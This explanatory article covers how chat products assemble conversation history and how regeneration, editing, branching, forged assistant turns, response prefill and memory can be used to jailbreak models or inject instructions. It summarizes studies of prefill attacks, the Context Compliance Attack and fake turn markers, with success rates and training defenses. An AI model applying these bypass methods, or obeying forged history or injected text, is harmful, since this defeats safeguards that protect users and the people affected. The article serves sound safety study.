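# Memory, regeneration, history editing and prefilling as ways to steer chat models

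## What does a chat product store, and who can change it?

Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on large language models, programs that take in a text and continue it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The companies train these models to answer helpfully and to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. The software around the model lets people ask for a second answer, rewrite an earlier message, split a conversation in two, or have the assistant remember things about them from one week to the next. Programmers who access the model directly can do more, including writing the opening words of its reply.

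All these controls change either the text the model receives or the number of replies somebody draws from it. Attackers can also use them to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse to give, or to steer somebody else's assistant.

### One text per reply

The model does not store the conversation. Each time a user sends a message, the product assembles a single text for the model to work from. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025), a study of chatbots on public websites, lists what goes into this text: the system prompt, which holds the developer's core instructions; the history of earlier messages; and any extra material, such as passages retrieved from documents. If the assistant has memory, the product also adds notes from older conversations. The new message goes at the end.

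Each message in this text is called a turn and is labeled with a role. "System" marks the developer's instructions, "user" marks what the person typed, and "assistant" marks the model's replies. Companies train their models to give the roles different weight. According to OpenAI's *Create a conversation*, a reference page for programmers, system and developer instructions take precedence over the user's, while assistant messages are "presumed to have been generated by the model in previous interactions". That presumption can be wrong, because whoever assembles the text also writes the labels, and the model has no separate record of its past replies to check them against.

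Users feel they are talking to one partner who follows along because the product gives the model the transcript again on every turn. When OpenAI let users split conversations, Ars Technica's *ChatGPT’s new branching feature* (2025) compared this to copying a document to edit the copy, which is nearly a literal description.

### The same conversation in three places

Suppose someone asks for a vegetarian dinner for four, the assistant suggests mushroom risotto, and the person asks how long it takes. The model needs the first two turns to understand the last question. Some software has to send those turns to the model, and whoever controls that software can alter them.

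In a consumer app, the company stores the conversation and supplies it to the model. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot keep it on their own servers, as Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* points out. *Multi-Turn Conversations*, from the German company Aleph Alpha, explains how this kind of server works for programmers. The server walks backward through the chain of stored responses, puts them in chronological order, appends the new input and forwards everything to the model. The customer has less to send, but the model still processes the risotto turn again, and OpenAI bills programmers for all the earlier input tokens even when its own server fetched them. The app's user can go back and change "four" to "forty", but there is no button for changing the assistant's suggestion to a steak.

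By contrast, a stateless API (an interface through which one program calls another) keeps no conversation, so the caller sends the full history with each request. Anthropic's service for programmers works this way by default, and Anthropic tells developers in *Using the Messages API* that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude". A developer can replace "risotto" with "lasagne" in the model's earlier reply, and the model will most likely then give the cooking time for lasagne. Developers have legitimate reasons to edit the history, such as adding sample replies to show the style they want or shortening a transcript that has grown too long. But the same freedom permits a forged turn, an earlier message presented as the model's own that the model did not write, and Microsoft's researchers based their Context Compliance Attack on it. On its newer models, Anthropic also lets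 developers insert a system message partway through a conversation, with the same authority as one at the start.

API providers have begun to store conversations. Anthropic has a trial feature that holds a conversation until five minutes after the last request. OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface requires developers to manage the history themselves, while its newer Responses API can keep it on the server, as OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* explains. Server storage doesn't by itself stop developers from writing the assistant's lines. OpenAI lets them add up to 20 items at a time to a new stored conversation, including assistant messages.

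Developers seldom want to attack their own product, so the ability to edit a chat's history becomes a problem when their software gives it to strangers. Kaya and colleagues examined 17 plugins that website owners use to add a chatbot to their pages. Eight of them, used on about 8,000 websites, kept the message history in the visitor's browser and accepted it back with every request without checking whether it had changed. A visitor who knows how to alter a web request can rewrite the chatbot's earlier replies or add their own system message.

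The third setting is an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. The entire assembled text is on the user's own machine: the system prompt, the role labels, the risotto conversation, and the first words of the model's next answer. The user also sets the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Microsoft concedes that forged history is hard to prevent in this setting without redesigning the model's input to support cryptographic signatures. Even then, someone who controls the machine and the weights could presumably try to remove the check.

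### What the features are for

Regeneration means asking for a new reply to an unchanged conversation, as people do when an answer is dull or wrong. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token and the software usually picks one with some randomness, so the same text can lead to a different answer. Gemini Apps can regenerate only the most recent response and has arrows for switching between versions, according to Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps*. ChatGPT has a retry menu, and a retry can go to a different model from the one that wrote the first reply. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for March 2026 describe a change that made it easier to send the retry to one of the company's stronger reasoning models.

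Editing replaces a message the user has already sent. In *Refining messages and reloading responses in Copilot Chat* (2025), GitHub suggested that programmers edit messages to fix typos, add context and try different phrasings. Editing a prompt in Gemini triggers a new response, according to Google's *Use Gemini Apps*. What happens to the old version depends on the product. The small blog Artificial Ideas tested several assistants in May 2026 and found that Claude saves both versions but uses only the one on screen. If the user continues from the new version, Claude does not use the messages that followed the old one.

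ChatGPT now limits editing more than it used to. In a 2026 thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Restore the Ability to Edit All Messages in ChatGPT*, subscribers complained that they could edit only their latest message. Posters in another thread, *Cannot Edit Old Messages Or Reroll Responses*, said they could likewise retry only the latest response. Several had used editing for fiction or worldbuilding, for instance to go back and change a detail in a story, then continue from there. Some believed the change was meant to make conversations load faster. One of them had found a clumsy workaround that filled their chat list with branches.

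A branch continues a conversation from an earlier point without the messages that came after that point. OpenAI added a branch button to ChatGPT's web version in September 2025. The button copies the history up to the chosen message into a new chat and leaves the original unchanged, so a team can pursue two versions of a plan from the same briefing. Users can also do most of what editing allowed by branching just before an old message and typing a different one. Editing and branching both let a user backtrack, which means removing a refused message and trying another from the same point. The text the model receives then no longer includes the refusal.

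Response prefill is text that the caller supplies as the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues. Developers use it to fix the format of an answer or skip a preamble, but ordinary chat apps don't offer it. In Anthropic's example, the prefill for a multiple-choice question ends with an opening bracket, so that the next token is the letter of the answer. Claude 4.5 and earlier models still accept a prefill, though Anthropic has begun retiring them, and later Claude models return an error. Anthropic recommends other methods, such as asking for a format in the system prompt, but warns that an instruction there does not guarantee how the reply starts. People who run an open-weight model can use a prefill without a provider's permission.

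Persistent memory is information an assistant stores and reads again in later conversations. A user who mentions being vegetarian in March can ask for dinner ideas in June and get vegetarian suggestions without mentioning it again. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, the user's files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, depending on plan and region. Since June 2026, ChatGPT has been updating its memories automatically. Claude also saves topics automatically during a conversation and can search old chats when the user asks about them, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

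OpenAI and Anthropic both let users inspect, correct and delete memories, switch memory off, or open a temporary chat that adds nothing to memory. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's memory summary can omit details and that the sources listed under a reply may not include everything that shaped it. In Claude, memories from a deleted conversation remain until the user deletes them separately. ChatGPT may also keep memories from a deleted conversation.

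Unlike the other features, memory can draw on material from other people, which matters a great deal for security. For example, anyone who knows a user's Gmail address can send a message that memory might draw on.

| Feature | What it changes | User of a chat app | Developer using an API | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regeneration | How many replies someone draws from the same text | Yes, sometimes only for the latest reply | Yes, by repeating the request | No |
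| Editing a user message | The wording of a turn; later turns drop out | Yes, sometimes only the latest message | Yes, any turn | No |
| Branching | Which earlier turns the model receives | Yes, where the app offers it | Yes, by sending a shorter history | No |
| Writing earlier assistant turns | What the model appears to have replied before | Only if the app accepts unchecked history from the browser | Yes | No |
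| Response prefill | The opening words of the reply | No | On some models | No |
| Persistent memory | Which notes from the past enter a new conversation | Yes | Yes, if the developer's product has memory | Indirectly, through text the assistant reads |

A person running an open-weight model has all the powers in the developer's column.

### Two attackers

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce what it was trained to refuse. Kaya and colleagues describe it as involving two parties, a trusted company that provides the model and an untrusted user who wants to get around its safeguards. In this setup, the user attacks the model in their own conversation.

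Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. Neither the model's provider nor the developer who built an application on the model has reason to trust this person. The injection is direct if the person is the application's own user, like the visitor who rewrites a shop chatbot's history. It is indirect if the assistant reads the text in a web page, product review or document while working for someone else. The outsider in the table is an indirect attacker, who may also send the victim a link that fills in a prompt.

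Training a model to refuse harmful requests protects much less against the outsider, because an injected instruction can look harmless. The outsider might tell the assistant to forward a file or remember a preferred supplier, which would be normal requests from the account's owner.

The two attackers also work under different conditions. A user reads every reply, adjusts the wording and tries again, risking little more than lost time and a lost account. An outsider often can't see the reply and doesn't choose when the assistant will read the planted text. But when the assistant follows that text, it uses the victim's permissions and acts on the victim's files and mail, and if the text gets into memory, the attack may need to succeed only once.

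### Counting successes

Researchers usually report an attack's strength as its attack success rate, the share of attempted harmful goals for which a judge finds that the model complied. If a team tries 50 harmful requests and the judge finds that the model complied with 10, the rate is 20%. Two details can change this rate a lot.

The judge that scores replies may be a person, another language model with a scoring guide, or a simple program that looks for stock phrases of refusal. Such a program will count a reply with no apology as a success, even when its instructions are vague or wrong. A careful human reader would reject many of those replies. Prompt injection can be easier to score, since a program can check whether the assistant sent the email or called the tool.

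The other is the number of tries. If each try at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that complies once in ten tries will comply at least once in five about 41% of the time. When Microsoft tested its attack, the researchers made up to five attempts at each task on each model, checked the outputs by hand, and counted the task as a success if any attempt worked. This is a sensible way to measure what a persistent person with a retry button could get. But comparing such a result with a rate from single attempts can't show which model is safer, because a success in Microsoft's results could mean that the model complied at once or that it refused four times first.

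## Why does writing the start of a model's reply weaken its refusals?

When somebody asks a chat model how to break into a house, the model does not weigh a complete refusal against a complete answer. The reply grows one token at a time, and the probabilities for each token depend on the request and on the tokens already written. If *x* is the request and *y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃ and so on are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

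*P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *P*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × *P*(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

Refusal training can make a harmful reply very rare by making just one part of it unlikely, and the opening words are the easiest part to make unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that a model opens with words of agreement 2% of the time and refuses otherwise, and that after agreeing it gives harmful instructions 90% of the time. Someone who types the question gets instructions in 1.8% of replies (2% × 90%). An attacker who supplies the agreeing words as a response prefill gets them in 90% without changing the model, because the 2% no longer applies.

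Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed this explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They describe an extreme case in which training pushes the probability of the first harmful token to zero but leaves the probability of everything after it at one. Such a model would pass any test in which it writes its own first word. They claim that real models come close to this extreme, and they call the condition shallow safety alignment.

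### What refusal training changes

Qi and colleagues tested two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. Each comes as a base model, which only continues text, and as a chat model, which is trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Given 330 harmful instructions, the Llama chat model began 96% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma chat model began 97% with "I am unable".

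The researchers then started the base models' replies with openings like these. The base models had no refusal training, and without a set opening, the Llama model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma model to 85.4%. When the reply had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. In ordinary text, a writer who apologizes and declines to do something rarely goes on to do it, and a base model learns this pattern from the text it is trained on. Refusal training can therefore get most of its effect by teaching a few opening words.

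To check whether training had taken this shortcut, the team fed harmful answers to the chat and base versions of each model and compared their predictions at every position. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which at position *k* is

*D*ₖ = Σᵥ *P*_chat(*v* | *x*, *y*₍<ₖ₎) × log [ *P*_chat(*v* | *x*, *y*₍<ₖ₎) / *P*_base(*v* | *x*, *y*₍<ₖ₎) ]

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary and *y*₍<ₖ₎ is the answer up to that position. The divergence is zero when two models make identical predictions and grows as they part. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterward. Some way into a harmful answer, the chat model was predicting roughly what its untrained counterpart would.

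Ordinary training gives a model little reason to refuse once its reply has begun to comply. The sample replies that people write for it to imitate don't start giving bomb instructions and then refuse. Later training scores the model's own replies, but a model that already answers harmful requests with an apology almost never produces the harmful openings that would be penalized.

In the prefill test, the researchers gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the first tokens of a harmful answer and let it continue. The attack succeeded 42% of the time with five tokens, 52% with ten, and 57% with forty. The small increase after ten tokens suggests that the first few matter most, since longer prefills also give the model more of the answer.

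Later work suggests that the model still represents the harm at that point. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the markers that normally open an assistant turn into the middle of a reply, then examined the model's internal state at those markers. A linear classifier could separate harmful from harmless replies far better there than at the reply's ordinary words, and the separation improved as the reply grew longer. Information about harm is evidently available deep into a reply but has little influence on the next word. That makes the weakness look easier to train away than if the information were missing.

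### The wording of the opening

If removing the first refusal were the whole story, any agreeable opening would do. It doesn't work that way, at least on newer models.

In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) tested three reply openings that a program can produce from any request. The first agrees and restates the request, the second adds a colon and a line break to the first, and the third replaces the agreement with a title in bold. They used 100 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, on three small open-weight models. Without an opening, each model refused more than 93% of the requests. At least one of the three openings worked for 22% of the requests on Gemma-7B, 90% on Llama-3.1-8B and 99% on Qwen3-8B.

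The combination helped on Llama, where the best single opening worked on 77% of requests. On Qwen, nearly all of the result came from the version with a colon and a line break, which worked on 98% of requests, against 61% for the plain agreement, even though the colon and line break add no argument for complying. The researchers suggest that models may resist openings that look unlike their usual style, and point out that none of the three naturally begins a reply with "Sure", even when the request is innocent. Qwen was also the least likely of the three to comply with a plain request, so low compliance in ordinary use did not indicate resistance to prefills.

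Gemma often continued the opening briefly, then broke off and refused, sometimes ungrammatically. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis saw all three models do this occasionally, Gemma most often and Qwen least. They don't have a firm explanation for the difference.

The largest test comes from FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tried 23 kinds of opening on 50 open-weight models. They wrote five versions of each kind for each of 179 harmful requests, most of them about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as successful only if two judge models both rated the reply as harmful, one of which also had to give it a high score for helpfulness.

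That gives an attacker 115 tries per request, and one could succeed by chance even without a prefill, so the team also sent each request 115 times with no opening. Under this plain repetition, DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests, which left little room for prefills to increase the rate. Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models were much more resistant to repetition, and prefills made a large difference for them. When every opening was tried, the attack's success rate was close to 100% on nearly all the models and reached 75% even on Qwen3-Next Thinking, the most resistant of the large recent ones. Larger models within a family were generally no safer than smaller ones.

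The success rate depends heavily on the content of the opening. Averaged over six large recent models with five tries each, a generic offer to help succeeded on 19.6% of requests, an agreement that named the topic on 47.1%, an invented scholarly citation on 67.5%, and an imitation of an internal system message on 73.7%. Openings that garbled the text, for example by reversing it, did badly.

Given these numbers, the early-token explanation needs amending. A prefill takes up the place where a model usually refuses, but if the prefill is only "yes", recent models can often still refuse in the next sentence. More successful prefills also make the harmful text a natural continuation, which lowers the chance of a refusal at later positions too.

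### Models that reason first

Many recent models reason before they answer, and they can refuse during that reasoning, but an attacker can also prefill it. Struppek and colleagues mostly prefilled the start of the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and several others then produced the harmful material in their reasoning and often refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these as successes because the reasoning contained orderly instructions or code. That is the right way to count for someone running the model on their own machine, but a service that hides the reasoning would have shown its user only the refusal.

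By contrast, prefilling the reasoning of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B worked on only 25% of requests, even with every kind of opening available, because the model usually went on to note that the request broke the rules. When the researchers left the reasoning empty and prefilled the final answer instead, the rate rose to at least 99%. Much of this model's resistance therefore seems to depend on being able to reason before replying.

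Skipping the reasoning can give the attacker worse answers. On a set of math problems that GPT-OSS normally solves 96% of the time, accuracy fell by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the opening. But one opening tailored to the model worked on 92% of the harmful requests and lowered math accuracy by only about five points. It imitated the short policy check the model usually writes and stated that the request was allowed. The team says the opening took little effort to write.

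These results all rely on automated judges, and nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. Most of the requests were also general. Struppek and colleagues expect the attack to work on more technical requests but did not test that, so the near-perfect rates are better evidence of how easily refusals give way than of how much a capable wrongdoer would learn.

### Attacks through a paid interface

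An attacker doesn't need the model's weights if the provider accepts prefills. *Prefill-Based Jailbreak* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models through APIs, using all 520 AdvBench requests. The static version of the attack begins every reply with the same fixed text. In the optimized version, a second language model reads the failed reply and writes a new opening, and a judge model checks the result. This repeats until an opening works or the tries run out. The paper also combined the static opening with ReNeLLM, an existing jailbreak that rewrites the request and places it in an invented scenario.

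The table gives the share of requests for which the judge model found harmful content.

| Model | Static opening | Optimized opening | ReNeLLM alone | ReNeLLM with static opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.0% | 99.2% | 89.6% | 95.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 57.1% | 99.6% | 81.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.7% | 87.8% | 76.4% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 36.5% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 87.2% |
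| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.1% | 22.7% | 37.7% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.0% | 12.2% | 63.7% | 74.4% |

Some of the optimized attack's advantage must come from having more tries, but the comparison has no control like FAR.AI's to show how much. The Claude rows are more informative. An opening alone did little against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but adding the same opening to a rewritten request nearly doubled how often the rewriting succeeded. A provider that tested prefills only on their own would have underestimated their effect.

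Li and colleagues also noticed that Claude's replies to the optimized attack often stopped after a few words, and they suspect a separate filter that cuts off harmful output. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, citing the same study, argue that input and output filters offer limited protection against prefills, but the truncated replies suggest that output filters can help. A filter that checks the text as the model generates it can work regardless of how the reply began, provided the company runs the filter and the attacker can't switch it off.

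A later commercial test found much lower success rates. In April 2026, Kien Do, a developer at the security vendor Trend Micro, reported results for 14 variants of the attack, which tried to get models to write malicious code or reveal their system prompts. Of 420 attempts on each model, 15.7% succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8.3% on Claude 4 Sonnet, 1.4% on GPT-4o and 0.5% on GPT-4o-mini. Trend Micro sells the scanner that ran the test, so it has an interest in customers taking the problem seriously.

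The percentages are the share of single attempts that succeeded, so they can't be compared with FAR.AI's, which allowed 115 tries per request. They also don't measure prefilling alone, because most of the successes came from variants that also forged earlier turns in which the model accepted a new persona. Do gives no success rate for the same requests without an attack. One of the published examples of malicious code is a one-line script that makes a browser display an alert.

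The GPT-4o results are in some doubt because the model may not have continued the prefill. Li and colleagues excluded GPT-4o because OpenAI does not support prefill on it, while Do reached it through Microsoft's Azure and recorded the prefill as accepted. An interface can accept a final assistant message and still have the model start a fresh reply after it. In Do's printed GPT-4o example, the reply opens a new JSON object instead of finishing the one supplied, which looks more like a fresh reply than a continuation.

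The clearest result is that the attack never reached the model when the service returned an error for any request ending in an assistant message. This happened with Claude Opus 4.6 and with two open-weight models that Do accessed through Amazon's Bedrock service.

### Why developers used it, and what replaced it

Prefilling was popular because the mechanism that gets past a refusal also skips opening pleasantries. A program that expects JSON, a common format for structured data, will fail if the reply begins with "I'm happy to help." If the developer writes the opening brace, the model is very likely to continue with the data. Anthropic's older guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended this and also suggested starting a reply with a character's name to keep the model in role during long stories.

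OpenAI also saw the appeal of prefill but decided against it. Do quotes one of its engineers, who told developers on the company's forum that the trouble with prefill is that "it's so effective, it gets around some of our policy/safety training".

Anthropic offered the feature for longer, though by October 2025 its guide said that prefill did not work with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before replying. It then dropped prefill with Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* explains the change to developers by saying that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefill unnecessary. It does not give safety as a reason, although the change closes the attack on those models. When the small Claude Haiku 5.5 came out in October 2026, the release notes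 listed prefills among the things that could break code written for Haiku 4.5.

For fixed formats, the main replacement for prefilling is a feature that Anthropic took out of beta a week before Opus 4.6 appeared. The developer sends a schema, which describes the fields the reply must contain, and Anthropic's *Structured outputs* promises valid JSON that matches it. A related option applies a schema to the inputs Claude sends to outside tools. It relies on what Anthropic calls grammar-constrained sampling, in which the software allows only tokens that keep the output valid. This is better than a prefill for a developer who needs JSON, because the constraint applies to the whole output, while a prefilled opening brace fixes only the first token.

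Removing prefilling hurt other uses more. In its guide, Anthropic advises developers who want to avoid a preamble to tell the model not to write one and to strip out any that still appear. To resume an interrupted reply, it advises quoting the reply's last words in a user message and asking Claude to continue from there. Anthropic also acknowledges that some developers used prefills to get around unnecessary refusals, and says clear prompting should now be enough. Those developers used the same technique as jailbreakers, though for better reasons, so a provider can't easily keep the feature for one group and withhold it from the other.

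Unlike a prefill, these replacements leave the model to write the opening itself. If a user message tells the model to begin with certain words, the first factor in the product applies again, because the model can generate a refusal instead. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, drawing on earlier work by Wei and colleagues, say that inserting an agreement succeeds more often than requesting one.

Their own experiments suggest that a determined attacker can narrow the gap. They used an automated search to find strings of tokens that make an agreeing reply likely, placing the string either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. Placing it in the reply at first looked far better, by as much as 64 percentage points on Llama, but the two searches had aimed at slightly different agreeing phrases. When both aimed at the same phrase, the string in the user's message did as well or nearly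 as well on Gemma and Llama, and only Qwen still showed a clear difference. This kind of search needs access to the model's weights and far more computing time than a prefill, so removing prefill still takes away the easier version of the attack. Removing prefill affects only the end of the conversation, though, and developers can still write Claude's earlier turns.

### What training can do for open-weight models

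A provider can reject a prefill only if the request passes through its servers, and users can run open-weight models on their own hardware. According to Do, popular programs for running such models, such as Ollama and vLLM, accept prefills by default. Amazon's service rejected all 420 attempts to prefill Llama-3.1-8B, while Dotsinski and Eustratiadis got the same model to comply with 90 of 100 requests on hardware they controlled.

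For a downloaded model, the resistance has to be in the weights. Qi and colleagues proposed training on what they call safety recovery examples. Each one consists of a harmful request *x*, the first *k* tokens of a harmful answer *h*, and then a refusal *r* that breaks in mid-sentence. The training minimizes

α × E[ −log *P*(*r* | *x*, *h*₍≤ₖ₎) ] + (1 − α) × E[ −log *P*(*y*′ | *x*′) ]

where E is an average over the training examples. The first term rewards the model for refusing after a bad start. The second uses harmless requests *x*′ with the model's own original answers *y*′, so that it doesn't forget how to be useful. Half the time *k* was zero, an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The weight α was 0.2.

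With only 256 harmful examples, this cut the success rate of prefills on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 42–57% to 3–5%. The model's helpfulness fell only slightly, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model in a standard comparison dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%. But the test prefills were 5 to 40 tokens long, well inside the range the model had trained on, and all of them opened harmful answers. The experiment did not test invented citations or fake system messages, and it predates FAR.AI's findings about how well those work.

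Other methods have since had mixed results. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) repeats the depth measurement on models given safety training in stages. The staged training suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe reply, and it also improved resistance to prefills. This supports the idea that resistance depends on depth, since the gain came from a different kind of training than Qi's.

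*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports on a defense designed against jailbreaks in the user's prompt. Across five models and prefills of 5 to 25 tokens, the defense lowered the average success rate of prefills from 49.6% to 21.7%. On Llama3-8B, however, prefills still succeeded at least 83.5% of the time, and the paper acknowledges that some models may need training aimed specifically at prefills.

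Attackers can choose how to word a prefill, so one defense is to vary the openings used in training. *INSEP* (2026) describes a defense that draws a new opening for each harmful request at every training step, from a pool of 86 that range from formal phrases to headings and code blocks. Its tests use openings outside the pool, including forms with a line break and with a title. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis urge researchers to stop testing defenses against one familiar phrase, and these tests come closer to that. They knew of no published test of the existing training defenses against even a small set of different prefills, let alone against an adaptive attack, which is redesigned with knowledge of the defense.

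Someone who holds the weights can also change the model instead of prefilling its reply. Struppek and colleagues compared their attack with "abliterated" models, copies whose weights have been edited to remove refusals. These complied with between 78% and 98% of the requests, roughly what prefilling achieved when every opening was available. When another language model compared the answers, it rated the edited models' answers higher for Qwen3-Next and the prefilled ones higher for GPT-OSS. Six steps of retraining on 100 harmful examples also raised the original Llama-2 chat model's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%. Qi and colleagues found that their recovery-trained version often held up somewhat better but was still vulnerable to the same retraining.

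## What happens when an attacker writes the model's earlier replies?

With a prefill, an attacker writes the opening of the reply, where a refusal would normally go. With a forged turn, the attacker instead writes an earlier reply in which the model seems to have agreed to help. The model still writes the first word of its new reply and can still refuse. In the notation used for prefills, the attacker changes *x*, the text that *y*₁ depends on, but leaves *y*₁ to the model.

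### An offer the model never made

Microsoft's Context Compliance Attack, published in 2025, needs no ingenious wording or automated search. The attacker writes a message on a sensitive subject, then forges the assistant's reply. The forged reply briefly discusses the subject, says the assistant is willing to go further, and ends with a yes-or-no question offering the exact material the model would normally refuse to provide. The attacker accepts the offer in a final user message, which may contain only the word "yes", and sends the whole conversation to the model. As with the question about how long the risotto takes, the model has to read the previous reply to find out what the user wants.

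The researchers tried this on 18 models with 11 tasks, ranging from a recipe for methamphetamine to a profane rant about inflation. Each model got five tries at each task, and one success was enough to count the attack as working. Only the two Llama 2 models refused everything. Most of the successes came on the first try. A graphic sex scene was the hardest task. The researchers also noticed that a model that had complied on one subject often became more willing to discuss related ones, though they didn't measure this.

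This test is too small to rank the models or estimate how often the attack works. Even against a model that complied with 45% of attempts, the attack would fail five times in a row 5% of the time. The models might have completed some of the tasks without an attack, such as writing a story in which one man cuts another during a fight, but Microsoft gives no results for the same requests without the forged turn. Microsoft's blog post and its paper also report different results for several entries, including whether the attack got pipe-bomb instructions from GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

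The test does show that one simple forgery worked on models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta in the same period, so a single company's mistake is an unlikely explanation. Newer models have since replaced the commercial ones in the test, and their developers have had time to train against the attack, which Microsoft built into a free testing tool.

Llama 2's resistance is puzzling because the newer Llama 3.1 models complied with every task. Nor does Llama 2 resist jailbreaks in general, since prefills worked on its smallest chat model about half the time in tests by Qi and colleagues.

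### Why an invented reply carries weight

Duan and Qian (2025), in *Trojan Horse Prompting*, blame safety training. This training contains many harmful requests in the user's turn, and the model learns to refuse them there. The training does much less to prepare the model for conversations where someone has tampered with the assistant's turns. They call this asymmetric safety alignment.

According to *Dialogue Injection Attack* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), developers typically score only the final response in each conversation during ordinary chat training. The earlier replies serve as background, so the scoring doesn't directly reward a model for questioning whether it wrote them.

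Duan and Qian tested one model, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash that generates images. Forged turns succeeded more often than established jailbreaks placed in the user's message. Their explanation predicts this, but they couldn't see what Google had trained the model on, so other explanations remain possible.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence that models tend to stay consistent with the replies they are shown. The researchers asked models whether they agreed with stereotypes about 24 demographic groups. Vicuna, an open-weight model based on Llama 2, agreed 7% of the time, but 69% of the time after the researchers inserted two earlier replies agreeing with statements on the same topic.

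Consistency can also work against an attacker. *GRAF* (2025) describes an attack spread over several messages. In its examples, refusals and safety warnings left in the history made later refusals more likely, so the attack removes the warnings before continuing. Earlier replies can also cause problems when there is no attacker. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) gives examples of models as recent as GPT-5.2 carrying mistakes from their earlier replies into later ones, and avoiding those mistakes when the researchers left the earlier replies out.

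But models don't accept every statement that appears in their own earlier replies. Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination*, planted false statements in conversations and varied who appeared to have made them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite adopted a falsehood 0.1% of the time when it appeared as the model's own earlier statement. The rate was 23.5% when the user cited a source for it, 68.2% when it came with system authority, and 94.0% when an instruction told the model to accept it. On GPT-5.4, the correct answer remained the most likely next token in eight of ten checks.

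These results are compatible with Microsoft's. A model can compare a false statement with what it learned in training, which gives it good reason to correct itself. Microsoft's forged reply relies mainly on an offer to help, which isn't true or false in the same way. A forged turn therefore seems better at changing what a model is willing to do than what it accepts as fact, though none of these studies tested both on the same model.

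### Imitating a turn from inside a message

Unlike someone calling a stateless API, a person using a chat page can't label a message as the assistant's. But they can include in their message text that imitates the end of their turn, a reply from the assistant and another question. If the model reads the imitation as real history, the user has forged a turn without any special access.

An attacker can fake earlier replies by copying the markers that the model's developer puts between turns, but a service can filter those markers out. Wei and colleagues therefore searched for substitutes. They had a language model propose sets of role names and separators, then repeatedly kept the sets that worked best and varied them.

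Researchers tested whether a model accepted an imitation by giving it a short real conversation, planting a fake one in a user message, and asking it to repeat its last reply. An imitation succeeded if the answer contained more than half of the fake reply's tokens and less than half of the real one's. The best imitations succeeded 98% of the time on GPT-3.5, 92% on Llama-3-8B and 99% on Gemma-2-9B. Markers from other developers' models often worked too, but not reliably. Vicuna's succeeded 96% of the time on GPT-3.5 but only 1% on Gemma.

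A model can still refuse a harmful request when its history contains a fake reply agreeing to comply. On Vicuna-7B, a crude command to ignore instructions got past refusals for 2% of harmful questions, and adding a fake agreement raised this to 66%. The same addition left the rate at 1% on Llama-3-8B and at zero on Llama-2-13B. The high rates on the Llama models came from combining the fake history with other techniques, especially replacing the most sensitive words with symbols. On Llama-2-13B, replacing words worked on 68% of the questions by itself, 93% with a fake agreement, and 98% with fake examples as well.

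These rates count any reply without a stock refusal phrase. When Wei and colleagues had GPT-4 check for harmful content, the rates fell by less than six percentage points on average and by up to 15.

They also compared the fake history with a role-play prompt that used the same role names and messages but told the model to continue a conversation supplied by the user. The fake history did better on three of four models, including Vicuna-7B (73% against 53%) and ChatGLM2 (91% against 39%). The role-play prompt did better on the fourth, InternLM (82% against 73%). Most of these models seem harder to attack when the prompt says that the user supplied the conversation.

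Meng and colleagues instead used the model's real markers. Many developers publish these, and changing them hurts performance. When the team retrained a small Gemma model to use Llama's markers, its score on a standard test of helpfulness fell from 41.2 to 28.8. An attacker who doesn't know which of two published formats a service uses can mix both in one message and ask the model to repeat its last reply. The markers that appear in its answer are the ones it treats as ordinary text, which suggests that the service uses the other format. In the team's tests, ten queries identified the right format about 90% of the time.

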